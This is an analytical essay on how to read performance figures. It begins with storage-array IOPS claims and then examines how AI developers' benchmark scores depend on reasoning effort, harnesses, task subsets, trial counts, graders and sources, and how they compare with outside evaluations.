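In September 2024 Huawei introduced a new generation of its OceanStor Dorado arrays, with a specified maximum of 100 million IOPS and a response time of 0.03 milliseconds. In a test that Huawei commissioned, the research firm Omdia ran a real workload on an Oracle database and measured 2.58 million sustained IOPS at 0.07 milliseconds. StorageReview compares the two figures and calls the lower one "a useful reality check on spec-sheet maximums". The specified figure is about 39 times the measured one.

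It would be wrong to conclude that Huawei exaggerated 39-fold. The two figures imply very different numbers of requests in progress (IOPS × response time):

Oracle test: 2,580,000 × 0.00007 seconds ≈ 181 requests

specification: 100,000,000 × 0.00003 seconds = 3,000 requests

The ratio of 39 is therefore the product of two others. The specification implies 16.6 times as many requests in progress, and the response time in the Oracle test was 2.3 times as long. With 181 requests in progress, the array could not have gone beyond about 6 million IOPS even if it had completed each request in the specified 0.03 milliseconds. (If Huawei measured that response time under a lighter load than the 100 million IOPS, the peak figure took more than 3,000 requests, and the two tests were even less alike.)

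Requests to an overloaded array usually form a long queue, so response times climb. This array responded in 0.07 milliseconds, so it probably had capacity to spare, and the limit was probably the database or the servers running it. The longer response time may also have a harmless cause, since databases mix reads with writes and often move larger blocks than makers use to reach a peak IOPS figure.

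The size of the array also matters, because a product line's maximum normally belongs to the largest system a customer can order. StorageReview does not give the size of the array that Omdia tested. A Huawei entry in SPC-1, which also imitates a business workload, reached 21 million IOPS in 2020, eight times the Oracle result. So 2.58 million was probably far below the most that Huawei's hardware could do.

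Everpure (formerly Pure Storage) is a clearer example of the same effect. It projected more than 10 terabytes per second for its FlashBlade//EXA system. In MLPerf Storage, a system with 30 data nodes read saved model data at about 0.9 terabytes per second. At that rate per node, reaching 10 terabytes per second would take more than 300 nodes. The projection may be right, but few customers will ever buy a system large enough to test it.

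Huawei's figure of 100 million may still be too high. To find out, someone would have to assemble the configuration behind it and repeat Huawei's own test. The Oracle result gives an idea of what one database got from one array, which is probably more useful to a buyer than either the maximum or the ratio.

### Benchmarks that resemble no real workload

Fixed test conditions can make results comparable without making them relevant. For example, Lockwood criticises the IO500 ranking for using 47,008-byte writes. That size is not a multiple of 4KB, or even of 512 bytes, so the writes are unaligned, like those that slowed the Phoenix Pro. Lockwood argues that the test favours log-structured file systems, which handle unaligned writes well because they append new data in sequence. By this account, DAOS, one such system, has dominated the top of the list for a reason that matters little to users.

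Lockwood makes similar complaints in notes on an earlier version of MLPerf Storage. All three of its training tests imitate convolutional networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's language models. The test of saving a model's state makes the computer wait for each save to finish, whereas real training systems usually save in the background. Request sizes can also vary even when the benchmark's options are fixed. The medical-imaging test reads a whole file of about 140 megabytes, but settings on the test computer determine whether the storage receives this as requests of 128KB or of several megabytes.

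Lockwood's broader argument is that AI engineers rewrite their software to suit their storage. If one pattern of reads is slow, they switch to another, and a benchmark that keeps the old pattern then measures something nobody does any more. Companies rarely rewrite their business software this way, so storage makers optimise for the software, and Lockwood accepts that benchmarks work in that setting.

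Lockwood prefers to run the whole application and time it. In one such test of a system that runs language models, the software turned out to be saving data in 4KB writes. Engineers changed it to combine them into writes of a megabyte or more, and performance improved. A buyer relying on a standard storage benchmark might instead have paid for faster 4KB writes.

The objection is convincing on relevance, but whole-application tests are expensive, and their results apply mainly to the application tested. Lockwood also names VAST, which has never entered MLPerf Storage, as a system that simple benchmarks undersell, though VAST's competitors might disagree.

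### Independence or agreed conditions

Most of the evidence suggests that storage figures became more reliable because people agreed on how to test, rather than because outsiders did the testing. Independent testers got results that differed severalfold for both the Phoenix Pro and Samsung's 9100 PRO, probably because they used different settings. In the Huawei case, the company itself paid for the test that produced the far lower figure, so the tester's independence can't explain the gap. Makers and outsiders tend to agree when they measure the same thing, as with the seven data-centre drives that beat their ratings in Haas and colleagues' steady-state tests.

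Independence is still needed for other purposes. Makers are unlikely to publish tests that make their products look bad, such as those showing how little the Phoenix Pro's extra IOPS mattered in everyday use. Somebody also has to check that entrants obey the rules. In 2026 the ParaStor F9000, a Chinese system, lost first place in IO500 because it did not meet the reproducibility requirement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned Chinese supercomputer maker stripped of IO500 benchmark crown*. At the end of October, StorageReview's guide still listed ParaStor in first place, in a class of evidence it labels audited.

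It is harder to tell whether outside tests changed what makers publish. When SNIA completed the first version of its specification in November 2010, Intel's X25-E was already on sale with a data sheet that disclosed its slow random writes, so at least one maker of server drives may not have needed a standard to prompt it. Samsung, by contrast, came to use longer queues for its consumer drives' headline figures, and by 2025 the 9100 PRO's data sheet gave no speed for a single request. Two makers are too few to establish a trend, but these cases suggest that years of reviews and a published standard did not get every maker to state the speed an ordinary user would get.

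## Reading an AI developer's score: the settings behind the number

A tester who follows SNIA's procedure has to publish the settings along with the speed. AI developers have no such agreed procedure, so a reader has to gather the settings behind a score from footnotes, the system card (the technical report that developers publish with a new model) and sometimes other people's tests. Eight settings matter most, and each has a rough counterpart in storage.

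| Setting | Closest counterpart in storage | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The drive's model and firmware | A buyer can read a drive's firmware version but cannot inspect a model that runs on the developer's computers |
| Reasoning effort | Queue depth | Effort changes the answers themselves, sometimes for the worse |
| Harness and tools | The test program and its options, such as aligned writes | A harness can do part of the model's work |
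| Subset of tasks | The area of the drive under test | A small test area tends to raise the speed, but leaving out tasks can move a score either way |
| Number of trials | Rounds of a steady-state test | Writing changes a drive, whereas a model stays the same and its results vary by chance |
| Average, vote or best attempt | Average or peak IOPS | A vote over many answers has no equivalent in a drive |
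| Grader | The drive's signal that it has finished a write | Grading an answer can require judgement |
| Source of rivals' scores | Rivals' data sheets | A drive accepts any test, but a rival's model may refuse the questions |

### Which model, and how hard it reasons

A score listed under one product's name may come partly from another model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same trained model, but Fable has a safety filter that passes some requests to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, R&D World (2026) lists 88.0% for Mythos and 84.3% for Fable. The filter activated in 20.9% of Fable's trials, according to Digital Applied's (2026) account of Anthropic's system card. A member of the public who buys Fable should therefore expect the lower score.

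The filter can also trigger so often that a test score barely measures Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the site DeepLearning.AI, charts how often Fable 5 fell back on the weaker model, and on the ProgramBench benchmark the rate was 100%.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the scores it listed for Fable on two benchmarks came from Mythos, the stronger version. OpenAI disclosed this in a footnote. It also said it had tested its own models in a research environment or through its API (the interface other companies' software uses to access a model), and warned that ChatGPT's output might differ slightly because its instructions and tools are different.

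More reasoning effort usually raises both the score and the wait, much as a longer queue raises both IOPS and latency. Artificial Analysis' page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* includes the effort setting in its title. At that setting, each task in the firm's Intelligence Index took 44.1 minutes and cost $26.54, the highest cost among 73 models. A buyer who can't afford that needs the score at a lower setting.

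The highest effort setting does not always give the best result. Claude Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, at high rather than maximum effort. Anthropic first reported the opposite and corrected it two days later in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026).

OpenAI reported Astra's highest score at any effort level, so two scores in the same table may come from different settings, and there may be no single setting that produces them all. Similarly, a drive can't deliver its peak IOPS and its peak data rate at once. Reporting the maximum also favours lucky runs. Suppose a model has six effort levels that make no real difference to its score, and each result varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the six results will average about 2.5 points above the model's true score.

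### The harness and its tools

ARC-AGI-3 provides unusually complete measurements of what a harness can do. Its percentage score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed, so it is not simply the share of games solved. ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort levels in both of its harnesses and published the cost of each run, rounded here to the nearest $1,000.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
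|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harness made more difference to Astra's score than the whole range of effort settings. With no reasoning effort in the adapter, Astra scored 34 points more than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. In both harnesses the maximum setting was the cheapest, perhaps because a model that thinks harder about each move wastes fewer moves. The highest score is therefore not necessarily the most expensive to obtain.

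Memory explains the gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old messages. Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled, from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to a sixth. Aligned writes improved the Phoenix Pro's result by about the same factor.

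These two settings are general features of OpenAI's API. Other harnesses contain strategies for a particular test, and their results may not carry over to anything else. The news site The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-made harness on a game the harness's designers knew, but 0% on an unfamiliar game.

Tools raise a similar difficulty. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run its own programs. For one maze game, Astra wrote a route finder, then added code to handle combat and predict patrols' movements. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, and doesn't compare them with its human results because the people had no such help. Iometer is only a loose parallel, since no storage test program stores data for the drive.

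Harnesses matter less when a model only has to answer a question. Epoch AI tried several prompts and sampling settings with an open model on GPQA Diamond, the science test, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so differences of that size could be due to chance. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to repair software, changing only the harness made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The choice of API can also matter. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point gap between two APIs on tau-bench, a customer service test.

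### Tasks and trials on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. Most leading developers quoted it for years, although OpenAI has since dropped it because of its faults. Its history shows that a test can change a lot under the same name.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran 489 of the tasks and gave the model a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4 it ran all 500, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It seems to have kept those settings for Opus 4.5, whose score was an average of 5 trials. For Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials, and for Mythos and Opus 4.7 it went back to 5 trials, with reasoning at maximum effort. A chart of Claude's scores across these releases therefore reflects changes in the test as well as progress in the model.

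OpenAI changed less. From o3-mini onwards, it ran 477 of the 500 tasks and averaged four trials. According to Epoch AI, it left out the other 23 because of infrastructure problems, since each task needs its own working copy of a software project and these copies are hard to maintain.

A reader can work out how much the missing tasks might matter. Suppose a model solves 358 of the 477:

reported score: 358 ÷ 477 = 75.1%

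score on all 500 if it fails all 23 missing tasks: 358 ÷ 500 = 71.6%

score on all 500 if it solves all 23: (358 + 23) ÷ 500 = 76.2%

A rival that solved 370 of the full 500 tasks, or 74.0%, might be better or worse than this model, but one that scored 77% would be ahead even if this model had solved every missing task. The range of possible scores is 4.6 points wide here and would be 2.2 points wide for Anthropic's 489 tasks.

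Both extremes are unlikely. At its usual rate, a model would solve about 17 of the missing tasks, and its score would stay at 75%. Infrastructure problems have no obvious connection to a task's difficulty, although projects that are hard to set up may also be hard to fix.

The number of trials matters less than it may seem. An average over 25 trials is steadier than one over 5, but it is no more likely to be high. What matters more is how the developer combines the trials. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 60% of the time, each attempt is independent, and the developer gives it several attempts:

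- The average of any number of attempts is expected to be 60%.
- A majority vote over three answers is correct 64.8% of the time.
- At least one of four answers is correct 97.4% of the time.

Voting can also lower a score. If a model were right 40% of the time and always made the same mistake, a majority vote over three answers would be correct 35.2% of the time. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI used a vote over 64 answers for its model o1 and over 8 for o3. By GPT-5 it had apparently stopped voting and given the model tools, so the three models' scores measure different things.

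No formula can reliably convert a score for one attempt into a score for several, because the attempts are not independent. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, the four-attempt score would have been about 96%. Sol evidently kept failing many of the same tasks. Astra scored 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so comparing its four-attempt score with Sol's one-attempt score would have inflated its single-attempt lead from 32 points to 43.

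### Graders and rivals

Some benchmarks leave little room to dispute the grade. A program can pick out the letter in a multiple-choice answer, and SWE-bench Verified runs software tests on the model's code. Other benchmarks use a second language model to grade answers or play a customer, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of that model can affect the score considerably. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 to grade Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. Using one grader for every company's models is fairer than using a different one for each, but GPT-5.4 might still give higher scores to answers in the style of OpenAI's models.

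Rivals' scores need the same scrutiny as the developer's own, and those in a single table may come from many sources. For the Astra post, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional. For OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, it used a Claude score that the benchmark's creators had produced under the official settings. The Claude scores on BenchCAD, a design test, reflect three changes Anthropic had made to the test. OpenAI left Fable out of three biology and chemistry benchmarks because the model refuses most of the questions.

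Old scores are another problem. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4 using figures from March 2023. By the time of the launch, OpenAI was selling an improved version, GPT-4 Turbo, which Chan found outscored Opus on more than half of the benchmarks used to test both. Anthropic noted in a footnote that others had reported higher scores for GPT-4. Chan, who had used all these models, still thought Opus was slightly better.

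Developers could avoid the problem by running every model under the same conditions, but few do. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) sampled 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download and found that developers had done this in 8 of them. Language models did most of the reading for that study, though a script checked that their quotations were real.

Even a careful reader can miss a setting that affects a score. In July 2026 The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The article made clear that OpenAI had used its own harness. But Sol's score also came from the public games, while ARC Prize's leaderboard uses a mostly private set. The choice of games made a considerable difference. Under the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard.

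### Scores that changed within hours

OpenAI published the Astra post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies and found that several scores had changed. OpenAI changed some of them again in a later version.

| Score | 2:23 p.m. | About 5:20 p.m. | Next day | Later version |
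|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Sol, ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. The spokesperson said the company had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performs, and that the withdrawal had nothing to do with the scores.

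Chance could reasonably explain some of the changes. The FrontierMath scores closely fit a test of 41 problems, each worth about 2.4 points. Sol's drop from 83% to 80.5% would then be one problem. Fable's drop would be four, which is harder to attribute to noise of "a few percentage points". OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards, so it may have switched sources.

The Stanford researchers Reuel and Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", the practice of re-running tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They told Forlini that a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing. Astra's score on a coding test rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. In the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists, Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's run at maximum effort. The published score of 99.9% matches the run at high effort, so OpenAI probably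 replaced the maximum-effort score with the high-effort one. The 1.3-point gain could easily be luck, since ARC Prize runs each test once instead of averaging several runs.

But the changes did not all favour Astra. Two Claude models gained between one and two points on HealthBench Professional, and Sol's hallucination rate improved along with Astra's before both rates returned to their earlier values. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that settings often change in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to state what changed whenever they revise a score. Anthropic's changelog for Fable 5 is a small example of this.

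The ExploitBench score shows why such a note would help. This version of the test asks a model to exploit 20 recent vulnerabilities in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. A score of 5.5% means about one success, and 11.5% means a little over two, presumably averaged over several attempts. OpenAI told Forlini that it was considering going back to 5.5% because Sol's customers could not buy the reasoning level behind the higher score. It did so in the later version, but added a footnote calling 5.5% an artefact of the test's 300-turn limit, which real customers would not face. This leaves readers unsure which score describes the product. Astra's 39.0% is about seven times the lower score and a little over three times the higher one.

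### The case for tuned settings

OpenAI has a good defence of its ARC-AGI-3 harness. It trains its models to keep their reasoning from one step to the next, and ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex run them that way. A test that discards that reasoning measures the model under conditions few users will meet. Storage makers seldom have this defence, because a home computer hardly ever keeps hundreds of requests waiting. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level, so customers have little reason to avoid it.

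François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepts the argument. According to The Decoder, he rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general API settings open to every customer. He admits that companies may then compete under different settings, but can accept this if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

A maximum is also a fair measure of what a model can do, which is especially important to know when the ability is dangerous. OpenAI removed the six-hour limit from ExploitGym, another hacking test, to better measure what Astra and Sol could do. A low score caused by a poor harness would have been falsely reassuring.

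The defence is weaker when the reader wants to compare models or know what a particular customer will get. Many companies use one generic interface for several developers' models, and it may lack the features that raised Astra's score. Epoch AI adds that tailoring a harness to each model makes direct comparison difficult and risks fitting the harness to the test. Publishing both scores, as ARC Prize did for Astra, serves both kinds of reader if each score is labelled with its harness. But ARC Prize's *Results*, an overview that ran to 20 November 2026, gave one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness, with 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column as 7.78% for GPT-5.6.

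### A checklist applied to Astra

The following table applies the questions to two scores from Astra's launch post and system card. ARC Prize or the Stanford researchers sometimes supplied information that OpenAI's post left out.

| Question | ARC-AGI-3: 99.9% | Internal hallucination benchmark: 4.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Which checkpoint? | Astra, in OpenAI's research environment or API | The same |
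| Which reasoning effort? | "Maximum at any effort"; high, according to ARC Prize's table | Best at any effort, presumably the lowest rate |
| Which harness and tools? | OpenAI's API with two settings changed | Not in the post |
| Which tasks? | The semi-private games, according to ARC Prize | Number of items missing from the system card, according to Reuel and Hardy |
| How many trials, and how combined? | One run, according to ARC Prize's policy | Not in the post |
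| Who or what graded it? | A formula that compares the model's actions with people's | Not in the post |
| Where did the comparison scores come from? | Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness | Only OpenAI's own Sol, at 12.2% |

A reader can reconstruct almost everything about the first score, thanks largely to ARC Prize. The second is much harder to judge, even as a comparison between two OpenAI models. The improvement from 12.2% to 4.2% could be luck if the benchmark has 50 items, since it would mean only about four fewer errors. With 5,000 items it would mean 400 fewer, which is too many to be luck.

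## Comparing developers' scores with outside scores: how large the gap is

Outsiders cannot run OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, so they cannot check the 4.2%. Many other benchmarks are open to anyone, so outside scores can be compared with the developers' own. Researchers have done this for groups of models, and their results seem to conflict. In one comparison the developers' scores were less than a point higher than the outside scores on average, and in another they were five points higher. In a third, about half of the comparable scores differed by more than five points.

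### What has to match

Xiaomi reported a score of 83.7% on GPQA Diamond for its model MiMo-V2-Flash, and Artificial Analysis measured 83.5%. The example comes from SPAR's *How We Built This*, which explains the methods of a project by Sam Donahue, a fellow of that AI safety research programme. The 0.2-point difference is meaningful only if both parties tested the same model on the same version of the benchmark in the same way.

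Donahue drew on 5,031 scores measured by Artificial Analysis, 353 from Epoch AI (half of them developers' own) and 2,315 from LLM Stats, a site that gathers the figures developers announce. These collections use different names for the same things, so Donahue used a language model to group the names. For uncertain matches, Donahue ran the model three times and accepted the match only if all three answers agreed. Benchmark names need as much care as model names, because "GPQA" can mean the full set of 448 questions or the 198 in GPQA Diamond, and AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 are different exams.

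A large gap between two scores can appear because they were wrongly matched and belong to different models or benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) lists two scores for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The company Hugging Face reported 20.9%, and the evaluator Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organizations probably tested different models. In samples that Reuel and colleagues checked, their automatic matching had identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks.

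Method is the hardest of the three to match, because even standard software has different default settings. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI compared popular libraries for running benchmarks and found that the default temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was 0 in one, 0.5 in another and 1 in a third. Developers' test protocols also conflict on 38 of the 148 benchmarks for which Lin and Lin (2026) collected developers' scores in *Balance of Benchmarks*.

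Donahue graded a pair of scores Gold if the model, benchmark and method all matched, Silver if the match on one of these was uncertain, and Bronze if the methods were openly different. Donahue discarded pairs with different models or benchmarks.

### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI avoided most of these difficulties by running a single benchmark itself. For each developer, it used the best model it had tested.

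| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference (points) | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
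| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The average difference is about +0.7 points. However, Mistral published no GPQA result for this model, so Epoch AI used a figure in the Mistral row from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Without that row, the average is +1.1, and six of the seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch AI measured.

Epoch AI tested each difference for significance by dividing it by the standard error. For GPT-5, this ratio is 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.55, and it must exceed 1.96 to be significant at the usual level. The published score would therefore have to be 4.3 points too high for GPT-5, or 6.3 points too high for Claude Opus 4.1, to produce a significant difference. Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare, but its test was too weak to detect an over-estimate of 2 or 3 points in any one model's score.

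It was weak because most of the standard error comes from the choice of questions. With only 198 of them, a slightly different selection could easily have moved GPT-5's score by 2 or 3 points. That matters for estimating how good GPT-5 is at science in general. But OpenAI and Epoch AI used the same questions, so an unlucky selection would have affected both scores equally and cannot explain a difference between them.

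A paired test, which compares the two runs question by question, removes this source of error. Suppose a model always answers 158 of the questions correctly, always gets 20 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 20. Its score will average 84.8%, and by the usual formula the standard error is about 2.6 points. Yet a repeat of the same test would vary only because of the 20 uncertain questions:

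standard deviation of one run = √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 198 ≈ 1.1 points

If the developer ran the benchmark once and the outsider averaged ten runs, a gap of about 2.3 points would be statistically significant. Some of the differences in Epoch AI's table might be significant too, but to check, Epoch AI would need the developers' results for each question, which developers seldom publish.

The differences for the seven genuine self-reports average +1.1, with a standard error of about 0.4 based on their spread, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.1. These developers' scores were therefore probably a little higher than Epoch AI's, but seven models are a small sample, and the interval includes zero if Mistral's figure is added back. Even a real excess would not show whose scores were wrong, because the comparison cannot detect a bias in Epoch AI's own method, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

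A developer's score could be slightly higher than an outside score without any dishonesty. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, and found that most developers had reported a score above the median across many plausible prompts. A developer may have published the result for the prompt that worked best during development.

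More recent checks on GPQA Diamond also found close agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, tests models from American and Chinese developers. CAISI (2026) reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reproduced Z.ai's own scores on GPQA Diamond and the mathematics exam AIME 2026.

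These results are slightly less reassuring than they look, because CAISI ran the comparisons to check that it had set the models up correctly. If its score had been 5 points below the developer's, it would presumably have looked for a mistake in its own setup and tried again. This is sensible, but it makes the two scores more likely to agree whether or not the developer's figure is typical of the model.

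### 194 pairs on many benchmarks

In *Close, But How Close?*, Donahue (2026) found a much larger gap. Over 194 matched pairs, developers' scores averaged 5.0 points higher than outside scores. The 95% interval runs from 3.51 to 6.55, so chance alone is a poor explanation.

The width of the interval also gives an idea of how much the pairs vary. If Donahue treated the pairs as independent, the standard error is about 0.78 points, and the standard deviation of a single gap is much larger:

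0.78 × √194 ≈ 11 points

Because the gaps vary that much around an average of 5 points, some developers' scores must be far more than 5 points above outside scores, while many others are probably close to them or below. Subtracting 5 points from every developer's score would therefore be a poor correction. Breaking the gap down by benchmark does not help much either. Only 15 benchmarks had enough data, with about 13 pairs of scores each, so the average gap for one benchmark would typically be uncertain by about 6 points in either direction.

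Donahue found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers, but reports two p-values for this result, 0.13 in the description of the project and 0.29 on its front page, SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the two groups were really alike. Both values are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so in either case the data do not show a difference, though a difference of a few points could still exist.

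The project's pages also disagree on how much data it covers, with one listing 447 models and 291 benchmarks and another listing 449 and 350. Donahue calls the 0.2-point gap for MiMo-V2-Flash typical of the average bias, but the average bias is 25 times as large. The gap may be closer to the median, since a few very large gaps can raise an average, but Donahue doesn't say that.

These slips don't change the main result, but the way Donahue built the pairs matters more. The method check used recorded settings where they existed and a language model's judgement otherwise. Developers seldom record their settings in a form that a program can read, so the language model probably decided most cases. Some of the 5-point gap may therefore come from differences in how the tests were run.

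Donahue's own audit lists 27 problems with the methods. One serious problem is a tendency to select the reasoning versions of models, which could pair a developer's score for one version with an outside score for another. Donahue also excluded pairs whose gap was more than three standard deviations from the average for that benchmark. This removes typing errors but can also remove real and important gaps, and the audit describes the threshold as arbitrary.

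### An audit of 100,000 results

Reuel and colleagues asked more broadly how often anyone can compare two scores at all. By June 2026 they had gathered 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party.

When only one party has reported a model's score on a benchmark, that party is often an outsider, so the shortage of paired scores does not mean that developers' claims go almost entirely unchecked. Of the 401 models with a score on MMLU-Pro, 383 had only outside scores, 6 had only the developer's and 12 had both. For GPT-5, 186 of 213 results came from outsiders. Outsiders test many models, but often on benchmarks for which the developer gave no score. Only 180 combinations of model and benchmark in the collection had both a developer's score and an outside one.

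Reuel and colleagues compared 181 groups of scores in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model. They flagged 94 groups (51.9%) where scores differed by more than 5% of the scale, which is 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The share flagged was much lower, at 7.2%, among all combinations with more than one reporting party. Most of these combinations probably could not be flagged because the parties had reported no measure in common.

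The 51.9% is a weak measure of how far developers exaggerate, because the flag doesn't show which score is higher. A developer's score 6 points below an outsider's would count the same as one 6 points above. GPT-5's scores on the mathematics test MATH-500 range from 84.7% on LLM Stats to 98.9% at Artificial Analysis. Since LLM Stats collects developers' figures, the developer's score may well be the lower one. In other groups, such as Llama 3.2's, both scores come from outsiders.

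The flag also doesn't account for chance, which matters most on short tests. If a model always solves 25 of the 30 problems on an exam and has an even chance on each of the other 5, two runs with identical settings will differ by at least two problems, or 6.7 points, 34% of the time. On a test of 500 tasks, a 5-point difference means 25 tasks, which chance will rarely produce.

Missing settings make the differences between scores hard to investigate. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed for a re-run, even though for ordinary tests they required only the temperature and the maximum answer length. For the 180 combinations with both a developer's score and an outside score, outside testers had recorded 16.6% of the required settings and developers had recorded none. Actual reporting is probably somewhat better, because a developer may state a setting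 in a footnote that never reached the database.

### Why the results differ

Donahue's result is roughly consistent with the audit. If the gaps followed a bell curve with an average of 5 points and a standard deviation of 11, about two-thirds would exceed 5 points in either direction, which is not far from the 51.9% that Reuel and colleagues found. This is only a rough check because the real distribution is lopsided.

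Epoch AI's comparison is the exception, because none of its eight differences reached 5 points. If half of such pairs normally differed by that much, the chance of finding none among eight would be 1 in 256, so its sample must be unusual. The most likely reason is the benchmark, GPQA Diamond. It is multiple-choice, so the harness matters much less than it does when a model has to repair software. Epoch AI also ran every test itself, which avoids the mismatched names and versions that inflate gaps in large collections.

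A reader can therefore expect a developer's score on a well-known multiple-choice test to be within about 3 points of a careful outside score, and usually slightly above it. That expectation does not extend to tests of agents or to benchmarks that few people run. Donahue's 5 points is a reasonable first guess for a mixed group of benchmarks, but it measures the distance between two scores, not how much developers exaggerate.

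The outside score can be the inaccurate one. CAISI warns that its own scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, harness and limits on how much text the model may process. In an older case, LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU in one harness and 48.8 in another, according to *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). A developer who published the first figure would have seemed to exaggerate by about 15 points to anyone who used the second harness.

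### Which scores outsiders check

All of these comparisons leave out scores that no outsider has tried to reproduce. Artificial Analysis measures 13 of the 148 benchmarks in Lin and Lin's collection. Those 13 are popular and account for about a third of the scores that developers report, but someone else would have to check the rest.

Türkoğlu found a third-party evaluation in only 8 of the 40 technical reports from developers. In 22 of the reports, the developers had copied some or all of their rivals' scores from elsewhere.

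Outside scores are also scarcer for benchmarks where test settings matter more. In the audit by Reuel and colleagues, developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, the highest share of any category, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. If agent tests produce larger gaps, as their sensitivity to the harness suggests, the existing matched pairs of developer and outside scores understate the average gap across all the scores developers publish. The pairs may also be biased the other way, because outsiders have more reason to re-run a score that looks suspicious, but nobody has measured either effect.

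Developers also decide which benchmarks to report. The average model in Lin and Lin's collection has scores on only about 15 of the 148 benchmarks. CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows that this choice can change how capable a model looks. The model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, but more like GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's suite, which includes tests that are not public. CAISI had fixed its suite in advance, so it had not picked tests for their results. It had also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score, so comparing the two scores on that benchmark alone would have shown almost no gap.

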